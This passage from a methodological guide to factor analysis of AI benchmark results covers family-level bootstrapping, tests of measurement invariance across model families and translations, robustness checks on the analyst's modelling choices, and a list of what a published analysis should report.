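Ordinary bootstrapping draws systems at random, with replacement, and refits the model to each sample. This treats systems from the same family as independent evidence. Suppose 100 systems form 20 families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.6. An average over these systems is only about as precise as an average over $100/(1+4\times0.6)\approx29$ independent systems. The analyst should therefore draw whole families, as Desai and colleagues did for their confidence intervals.

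Leaving out one model at a time is a much weaker check. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) did this with 12 models and found average correlations of at least 0.97 between the new and original difficulty estimates. But each new estimate used 11 of the same 12 models, so high correlations were likely.

The families can be hard to define because developers do not always document a model's ancestry. If the weights are available, the analyst can compare them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) develops tests for this and applies them to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which belong to only six independent families. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, infer an evolutionary tree for 305 models from their behaviour and report previously undocumented relationships. Unrelated models can also behave similarly because they have similar abilities,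 so weights are better evidence of ancestry when the analyst has them.

A factor fails this check if it disappears or its largest loadings change substantially when one family is left out. The factor may still be a useful description of that family.

### Predict later systems

Holding out the newest systems, as in the BenchPress test, shows whether the factors apply to systems other than those used to estimate them. To test whether the factors measure capability, the analyst should compare their predictions with those of a model that uses only size and release date. If the factors predict no better, they may be only an indirect measure of scale.

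The pattern of errors can also help explain them. If new systems do better than predicted on old public benchmarks but not on new or altered ones, contamination is a likely cause. If the errors are large only in the continuous columns, the grader or the scoring scale may have changed.

### Compare columns across groups of systems

A factor has the same meaning in two groups of systems only if its columns respond to it in the same way. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. To test it in generalised PCA, the analyst lets column $j$ have a different intercept and different loadings for each group $g$:

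$$\theta_{ij}=d_j+\delta_{jg}+(a_j+\gamma_{jg})^{\mathsf T}f_i.$$

Invariance means that $\delta_{jg}$ and $\gamma_{jg}$ are zero. If $\delta_{jg}=1$ for one family, a system from that family passes a task with probability 0.73 when an equally able system from another family passes with probability 0.50. Some columns must have the same parameters in every group to keep the groups on one scale.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for differences in intercept between the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They fitted factors to five benchmarks without using the family labels, then estimated how much easier or harder each question was for each family than the factors predicted. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences and used them to rank models from owners whose results were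 not used to choose the questions.

The overall rankings hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 to 0.95. But on four benchmarks, 31% to 47% of model pairs from different families that were within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% for random subsets matched for topic and difficulty. The fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, did not show this excess. Family differences therefore affect close comparisons much more than the broad ranking. Zheng and Yang fitted between 8 and 128 factors and these differences still remained, so an analysis with two or three factors would probably leave larger ones.

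When invariance fails, the same factor score can't be read in the same way for both groups. The column is not necessarily faulty, since the family may have a real ability that the factors omit. *Position* (2025), a critique of giving AI systems human tests, argues that nobody can claim invariance for MMLU when developers have fine-tuned models on different data. That is a good reason not to assume invariance, but the analyst can still test how far it fails.

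*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests mixture factor models, which divide systems into groups with different loadings. A few dozen systems are probably too few to estimate such models well.

Different versions of a test can also break invariance. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated questions with their English originals. On MGSM, a multilingual maths benchmark, an average of 48% of the questions tested in each language differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. Translations should therefore have their own columns.

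### Refit with other distributions and weights

The last check varies the analyst's other choices, such as distributions, guessing floors and dispersions, just as the earlier test halved and doubled the weight of the continuous columns. A factor fails if it appears under only one defensible set of choices.

Kearns found one factor with a 72% share of the variation on raw accuracies, but two with shares of around 40% on log-odds, and a difference like this is a warning sign. Before concluding that a factor has vanished, the analyst should align the two fits, because rotation can change the factors' shares without changing the space they span. If the aligned factor scores still disagree, the conclusion depends on the choice of scale.

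### What to report

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI evaluation needs results for individual questions, because averages do not allow detailed diagnosis. A published factor analysis should include these results where possible, together with the following:

- **Systems:** the base model, size, release date, developer, scaffold and reasoning setting for every row, and the rule for including it.
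- **Tasks:** the source, test version, prompt and scoring method for every column, with the number of attempts in each cell and the reason for any gaps.
- **Statistical model:** each column's distribution, link function, guessing floor, dispersion and weight, and any penalties or priors.
- **Fitting:** the software, the number of random starts, and whether the best runs agreed.
- **Factors:** the results for neighbouring ranks, the unrotated solution, the constraints and rotation, and the correlations between factors.
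- **Uncertainty:** intervals from resampling whole families, and the number of families that support each factor.
- **Prediction:** errors on held-out systems and columns, separately for each format, beside those of a one-factor model and a model using only size and release date.
- **Checks:** the results of all five, including failures, and any factor that the analyst dropped or renamed because of them.
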